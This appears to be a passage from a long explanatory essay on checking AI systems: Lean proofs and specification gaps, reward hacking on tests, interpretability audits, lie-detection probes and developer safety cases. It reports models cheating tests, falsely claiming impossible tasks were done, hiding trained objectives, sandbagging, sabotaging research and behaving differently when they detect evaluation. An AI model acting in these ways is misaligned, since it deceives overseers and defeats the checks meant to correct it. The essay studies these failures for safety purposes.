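So a successful proof rules out many mistakes in the statement, but not the ones that make it trivial. How reassuring that is depends on the theorem. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that no one is known to have claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. That is fairly good evidence for a complete list, since a wrongly defined entry would probably omit a real group and make the theorem false. For Karazoupis's Goldbach, a successful proof would have been no evidence that the definitions were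 right.

People also overestimate what a certificate covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could wrongly assume that the Lean code proves the main result. A more recent release has a similar gap. Lean accepted OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which needs just one unusual sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the accompanying papers claim infinitely many, which the certificate doesn't cover. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the method behind one of OpenAI's two arguments, observes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that only the other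 argument has a Lean proof, and jokes that the unchecked one may be nonsense.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof with the right factors. They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one bound in the paper is stronger than the bound in the closest Lean theorem. Such mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they would matter to an engineer who used the explanation to decide how to change a system that the proof covers.

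Human proofs are not a much better standard. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) wrote a Lean version of a paper by human mathematicians, without using AI, and found many errors and omissions in the written proof.

The strong form of the claim holds for the statement given to a proof checker, but not for the argument that proves it. Lean can verify an argument that no person could follow, but if the reader misses a flaw in the statement, Lean will check a proof of the wrong statement. The reader has far less to check than they would without Lean, and Xena considers the job typically easy for an expert. It gets harder when the existing library lacks the necessary definitions. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines.

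### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is also software that people wrote. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. The proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, but the copy used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. That copy accepted the part of the proof that the kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

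Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the bug report, but the episode still raised doubts about the value of a second checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reported no known case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

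By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, that Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. So the developers also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language whose compiler is unlikely to contain the same bug.

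### A sorting program that returns nothing

Software can have a formal specification too, and the gaps in it are easier to see in a small example. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The developer writes this specification:

for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

If a specification requires only that a program's output be sorted, an empty list meets it, because the list has no two positions to compare. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list therefore satisfies the specification, and the proof is very short.

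If the developer adds that the output must be as long as the input, the program can still turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. If every output number must also occur in the input, it can return [1, 1, 1]. The developer can prevent both by requiring each number to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering rule, this leaves only one possible output for each list.

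Even a careful reader can easily miss the original gap, because every line in the specification is correct and the fault is a missing line. The gap is easier to find by testing whether the specification rejects deliberately bad outputs. The same test exposes the false version of Goldbach, since anyone who tries *n* = 20 will notice that 3 + 3 is not 20.

Even the repaired specification covers only the output, so a program could meet it and still run far too slowly or leak the list. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the statement separately, and comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves that statement. The reference lists a mistake in the person's statement among the things that can still go wrong.

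### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Most software has no formal specification. Developers run it on examples instead, which takes less work but leaves most inputs untried. If a program fails on a share *f* of inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A fault that affects one input in a thousand goes undetected in a hundred such tests 90% of the time.

Developers also use tests to train models. The model attempts a problem, a program runs the tests or compares the final answer with a known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program's result serves as the reward, which in RLHF comes from a model trained on human ratings. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect that result. But training reinforces whatever passes, including attempts that pass without solving the problem.

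Hard problems make this worse. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts cheat in a way the tests don't detect, and training makes all passing attempts more likely by the same factor until almost none fail. The less often the model could solve the problem honestly before training, the larger the share of its attempts that cheat afterward.

| Problem | Honest solutions before training | Cheating before | Cheating after |
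|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| Impossible | 0% | 1% | 100% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but real models also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites Anthropic's own figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks with no honest solution. Cheating here roughly means getting the tests to pass without doing what the task asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. The two companies measured different behaviours, so the figures don't show which model was more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

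Impossible tasks are useful for measuring cheating because any pass must be a cheat, so nobody has to read the code to detect it. But they only show what a model does when honest work can't succeed, and in ordinary tasks it usually can. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how much of Opus 4.7's everyday code was fraudulent.

A developer can keep some tests hidden and use them only for measurement, as Wen and colleagues did with the benchmark's harder tests. This works only if the tests stay hidden, and even a score alone can reveal them, as it did to Anthropic's research agents.

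### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to what an AI does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple to develop the approach.

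For example, an AI might control the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre water tank, with the specification that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, an open valve adds at most 50 litres a minute, and nothing else adds water. Engineers fit the valve with a lock that checks the level once a minute and, if it is above 950 litres, keeps the valve shut for the next minute. The proof has two cases. If the level is 950 litres or less, one minute of filling brings it to at most 1,000. If it is above 950, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. So if the tank starts with no more than 1,000 litres, it never overflows, whatever the AI decides.

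Supporters can point to those last words. The guarantee covers every strategy the AI might invent, including ones no tester would think of, whether the AI is helpful, confused or hostile. Nobody has to approve each turn of the valve. A test, by comparison, shows only how the AI behaved during the test.

The objection is that people must still judge the world model and the specification. If someone leaves the lid off and rain adds 10 litres a minute, a tank at 945 litres can reach 1,005 in the next minute and overflow, even though the proof is still valid. The specification also has a gap, because an AI that never opens the valve meets it but leaves the factory without water, much as the sorting program returned an empty list.

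Doubt about the world model can greatly weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. They can then conclude only that the chance of an accident is at most about 1%. A better verifier would barely change that figure, so improving the guarantee depends on better judgment about the world model.

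Supporters can reply that engineers would be judging a written document, with time to argue about it and test it against data, and that the same world model could serve many AI systems. Their task would be much easier than that of a developer answering two hundred permission prompts a day. But the reply gets weaker as the AI's job gets broader. Engineers can list most of what adds water to a tank, but no one has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose assistant's advice could affect its users. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, notes how hard it is to define an objective that fully captures what people intend. He favours control-engineering methods that treat uncertainty as part of the problem and aim for safety with high probability, which he thinks may suit language models better than absolute guarantees.

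### Safety questions a machine can check today

Proof checkers are best suited to questions about the ordinary software around a model. Con-leche is an encouraging example, because an AI wrote a program that other people's security depends on, and a machine checked the proof that its algorithm is sound. Developers could try to prove similar things about a control system, for instance that a sandbox never lets an agent write outside its own folder, or that a permission system never releases a password without the required approval. These properties can be stated briefly, so several people can read the statements before anyone relies on them. The proofs would still depend on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

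Automatic tests can check more kinds of things than proof checkers can, such as whether new code still does what the old code did, but their results are less conclusive. They work best when the system being tested can't see them or train on them.

Other safety questions, such as whether a model is honest, have no agreed formal statement to check. Much of the research that would support a deployment decision consists of similar tasks without clear criteria. Intent is hard to formalize even for simple instructions. Engineers can prove that an agent cannot reach the customer database, but if it has a legitimate reason to use the database, they cannot prove whether "clean up the old records" meant deleting the particular records it selected.

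## Auditing a model by its internals instead of its answers

A proof checker can't establish whether a model is honest, and the model's own answers are weak evidence because a dishonest model can say the same things as an honest one. A model may also behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that awareness of being tested influenced something the model chose to do in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those with the earlier Opus 5.5. An auditor who sees only the answers may be unable to identify those conversations.

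Auditors can also study the model's internals. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations. The answer depends on these numbers, but they may also contain information that the answer leaves out, such as a sign that the question looks like a test. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, counted internals among five sources of evidence about a model and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode without intervention. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

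### Four teams look for a hidden aim

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model had learned about flaws in reward models, and it gave answers it believed a reward model would score highly, whether or not they suited the user. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

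Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing the aim. Three could study the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the aim. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label.

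This result favors access, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the same three teams also had the training data. The sample is also small. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the fourth team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time.

### From activations to named features

A single activation rarely has one meaning, since it may rise for several unrelated topics. Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers, and that only a few concepts are present at once. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations *x* as a sum of such directions:

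*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction, or feature, and each *z* is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present. If *x̂* is the rebuilt list, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the *z* values to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. At the layer they studied, each token has 2,304 activations. The autoencoders rebuilt these from 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

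Each feature initially has a number but no label. To label it, a person reads the passages where the feature is most active and decides what they have in common. Researchers often have a language model write the label instead, then score how well the label predicts where the feature is active. Either way, the auditor needs the label to describe what the feature represents in the model, and a label can fit the passages without doing that.

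### Labels that fit by accident

Korznikov and colleagues tested this by building artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In their more realistic version, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, normally a sign of success. But three of the four found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, whereas an auditor is often looking for something rare, such as an aim that affects one conversation in a thousand.

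Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. The remaining parts of the restricted versions could still learn, and in one version the directions themselves could turn by up to 37 degrees, so these versions weren't pure noise. Still, a high score evidently doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model itself and found that features from a model that had learned nothing could get explanation scores surprisingly similar to those from a trained one.

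The number of features adds to the problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that anyone who searches thousands of features for a link to some concept will find many that seem linked by chance. If an auditor checked 73,728 unrelated features for a link to deception, and each had a 1% chance of passing the check by luck, about 737 would pass. The auditor could then read through a few dozen of those and pick the most convincing.

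### Testing an explanation by experiment

Interpretability researchers can fairly reply that a label can be useful as a guess about what to test. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent repeated the audit by Marks and colleagues. It used the model's internals to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by questioning the model. Because the confirmation comes from the model's behavior, it would be just as good if the label had been wrong and had led to the right guess by luck.

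Tests on the internals themselves are less conclusive. Researchers can change a feature and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the feature's label. But in Korznikov's comparison, the partly random autoencoders did as well as the ordinary ones on such a test (0.73 and 0.72).

AI agents also let researchers repeat an audit, which people can't do once they know the answer. A single agent solved the Marks audit 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to success. However, it had used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may not hold for other models.

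Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench* and got a less favourable result for internals. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which did not use internals. That tool had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

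Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped or hurt depending on how the model was trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had only the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, which hid their behaviour better, the tools lowered the rate by about four points. Training on documents may also explain some of the earlier success, because Marks and colleagues used documents of the same kind to train their model. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the tools.

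Two of the behaviours show that an audit's success can depend heavily on the investigator's interpretation. For one model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder produced a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

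Experiments are also better at confirming a suspicion than at clearing a model. One of the models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. An auditor who tested for excessive praise without claiming to work at Anthropic would have found nothing wrong. Experiments can also miss problems in a model that recognises tests, because it may recognise the experiment as one.

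Behaviour may be enough to expose a model that does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. Bowman then audited these three and two other models, and classed all five correctly within two hours, using transcripts that an automated agent had produced. The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost among thousands of transcripts, and Bowman found it by reading those with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. He was more reliable than the agent here, but he was an expert who does this job for Anthropic's real audits.

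Even when everyone accepts a finding about a model's internals, its meaning can remain unclear. To get its figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had one AI investigate the model's internals and a second score the results from 1 to 10, counting 6 or more as awareness that had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, someone using the audit to help decide whether to deploy the model can't tell whether the 43% reflects serious misbehaviour or a few extra polite phrases.

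### Training a probe to detect lies

Sparse autoencoders are useful when auditors don't know what they are looking for. When they do, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. A lie-detecting probe takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect replies that they can label as honest or as lies.
2. They run each reply through the model and record the activations *x* at one layer, often averaged over the reply.
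3. They fit a weight for each activation so that σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) is close to 1 for lies and to 0 for honest replies. Here *w*·*x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function that reward models also use.
4. They choose a threshold above which the probe reports a lie.

People supply the labels and set the threshold, but nobody has to know the true answers to the questions the model later lies about. If probes were reliable, they could catch lies that no overseer would notice, and software could use them to decide when to prefer a person's answer to an AI's.

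Lie detectors for language models have not been reliable so far. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects honest and dishonest replies from these models. In a dishonest reply, for example, a model denies knowing the answer to a harmful question or contradicts how it has described itself. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that detectors performed close to chance in many of the *Liars' Bench* settings.

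Cooney and colleagues then compared models following an instruction to lie with models that had learned to lie through training. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
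| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers set the thresholds so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1% on the trained liars, the first probe caught only about 5% of their lies and the second about 31%. This was partly because of the threshold. Given one lie and one honest reply, the first probe still scored the lie higher about 75% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies. But developers need labelled examples of the lies they fear to choose a better threshold. Thresholds can also be wrong because of problems in the code. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code for the first probe, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught in the original experiment from at least 96% to 73.2%.

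Across 31 models, probes detected lies better in the more capable ones, at least when the models had been told to lie.

### What the labels teach

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this mistake. In one test, the researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then gave the probe two replies, "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would label the true answer a lie. A second test made the false answer the more likely one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed it. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers' own probe, which they trained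 partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, but it still needs a test designed by someone else.

This kind of error also misleads experienced auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit for models that hide their abilities, in which the auditors misjudged most of the models. Their probes correctly flagged one model, but also falsely flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had trouble deciding which warnings to trust.

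Researchers disagree about which replies to label as lies. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because the model says otherwise in its usual role. Cooney and colleagues think the model may sincerely adopt the belief along with the role, in which case it isn't lying. More labellers wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a lie.

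Researchers who train a model to lie must also show that it believes the opposite of what it says, because it may just have learned to repeat a false sentence. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, the model used feminine forms and stated the belief openly in its written reasoning. An AI judge that could read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

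The researchers acknowledge that testing a lie-detection probe is circular, because showing what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection. They can test a probe only on lies they can expose in some other way. A lie that leaves no other evidence gets labelled as honest or never enters the test, so nobody knows how often a probe would catch such lies.

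## Deciding whether a new model is safe

After testing a model, its developer must judge whether the results justify deploying it. The people who decide have a lot of evidence, including honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, probes of the model's internals and reports from staff. They have time and can consult specialists, but nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can calculate how often such groups approve a dangerous model.

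Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what deciding whether a model is safe involves. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings argues for eight claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support that one. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. According to the report, each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Somebody had to judge how much each piece of evidence proves and how much all of it proves together.

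### Tasks without an answer key

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people are bad at this kind of judgment. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few people could define a bus precisely. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment of them is also systematically flawed, because asking more people doesn't remove a shared error.

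One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a model's aims. A developer can't safely put a new model in charge of something dangerous to see whether it acts against its users. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as a weaker model trained to misbehave, and judge how far the results apply to the new model. Another such task is combining many uncertain findings into a single estimate of risk.

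Scientists have often made bad judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on correcting its mistakes later, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead to a dangerous model being put into use before anyone finds the error.

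This argument is too pessimistic about ordinary faults. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was flattering people, and withdrew it. The argument applies best to a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage, since early use of such a model would only reassure people.

### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-written research

Developers hope to have AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. An agent might sabotage this work, but Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if no agent intends harm. They give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find than errors in human research.

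Training a model on human approval rewards research that looks right to its judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones the judges overlook. Wen and colleagues measured this with short answers and small programs. Reviewers of a research paper have more time to think, but the flaws can also be subtler.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers don't think to look for those. An agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would then know it was being tested. That is easy to fix once someone notices it. A model might also recognise from small quirks of style that another AI wrote the test, and few reviewers would check for that.

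The work of many agents may have the same faults because the agents share weights, training data and reward models. Human scientists also share training and fashions, but Shi and colleagues found that models' errors overlap more with one another's than with people's.

These problems get worse as the number of papers grows. A reviewer with 100 hours can spend ten hours on each of ten papers, but only six minutes on each of a thousand. Checking every pair of papers for shared assumptions takes 45 comparisons for ten papers and 499,500 for a thousand.

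The last reason is that solutions for very capable AI may depend on concepts or rules of thumb that people can't follow at all. Mathematicians can accept a proof they don't understand if the program Lean has checked it, but no program can check in the same way whether an experiment is relevant to a model's honesty.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Agents could also help, for instance by rerunning every experiment in a paper, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. The argument gets stronger if agents start to design the measures as well as the experiments. People invented the "performance gap recovered" measure, and Anthropic's agents only tried to raise it. If an agent invented a flawed measure,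 the flaw would affect every later study that used the measure, and reviewers might be less likely to spot it.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if every study is sound, an assessor can combine them wrongly. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start even, and ten studies each double them. If the studies are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

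Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. After reading them, the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case the studies are worthless and the odds are still even. With *n* studies and a chance *q* that the shared assumption is false, the chance that the model is unsafe is

(1 − *q*) × 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) + *q* × 1/2.

| Number of studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if *q* is 10% |
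|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The true risk with ten studies is about fifty times what the assessor would calculate by assuming the studies are independent. Ten more studies of the same kind would barely change the risk. A single study that tested the shared theory and cut the doubt about it from 10% to 5% would lower the risk to 2.6%.

Anthropic's four supporting claims also raise the question of whether they could all fail for the same reason. If they couldn't, several findings that each make something unlikely can together make it very unlikely. But if models can recognise tests, both the earlier models and the current ones could have looked better than they were. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by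 Claude, which may have the same blind spots as the Claude models being assessed.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same interpretability method, but others are not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs may not be enough. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

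The decision also has to be made repeatedly, because in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to assess the next. If each of ten successive models had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was unsafe. If all ten assessments instead relied on the assumption in the example, that chance would be only about 11%, but about half of the models would be unsafe if the assumption were false.

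### A safety case that relied on ordinary oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do that, DeepMind reasoned, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

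Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, but objects to its reasoning about why an AI would need stealth. DeepMind had claimed that people working under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. If only the most skilled saboteurs could get past that oversight, an AI under similar oversight would need to match their skill. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported the claim with only a short paragraph appealing to past experience with employees, and gave no worked examples or formal analysis.

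They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything.

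If an honest mistake can get past the reviewers, sabotage that looks like one might too, so these accidents are relevant to DeepMind's claim even though it concerned deliberate and covert harm. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers had set for severe harm. CrowdStrike alone is enough to refute "cannot", though it doesn't show that such harm is likely.

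The objection matters because the safety case used human oversight as its standard. If that oversight is weaker than DeepMind supposed, a model needs less stealth to evade it, and a test showing that Gemini falls short of the best humans is less reassuring. The safety case may also soon stop applying. It relied partly on Gemini's lack of situational awareness, an ability developers are trying to build into models because it makes them more useful.

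The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's deployment or had written it as research. The company had clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

### Asking the staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of the company's researchers, which might speed up AI development dangerously. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to rule out that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

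METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked unanimously reassuring even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%.

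Five of them did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the wording.

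METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers and counted an alarm only if the second check confirmed it, so it could correct mistaken alarms but not mistaken reassurances. If one in five answers of either kind came from a misreading, about two of the eleven reassuring answers would have been wrong and would have stayed in the results.

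The survey's wording may have influenced employees too. It opened with a statement that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the question in the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report didn't provide enough evidence to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The decision to release it seems to have been right, but Anthropic made it with weaker evidence than METR had by the spring.

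### A threshold of two

The next dispute was about a numerical threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress in its models to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

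In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. The private version, which METR read, was even less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

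Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but the public one made the speed-up look smaller than the company's own figures suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Measuring to the second decimal place could not have settled this, because the uncertainty was much larger than that. METR's best estimate for October was about two, but its team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the published part of the evidence gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 if models from other companies are included. An estimate slightly below the threshold is therefore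 only weak evidence that the true value is below it too.

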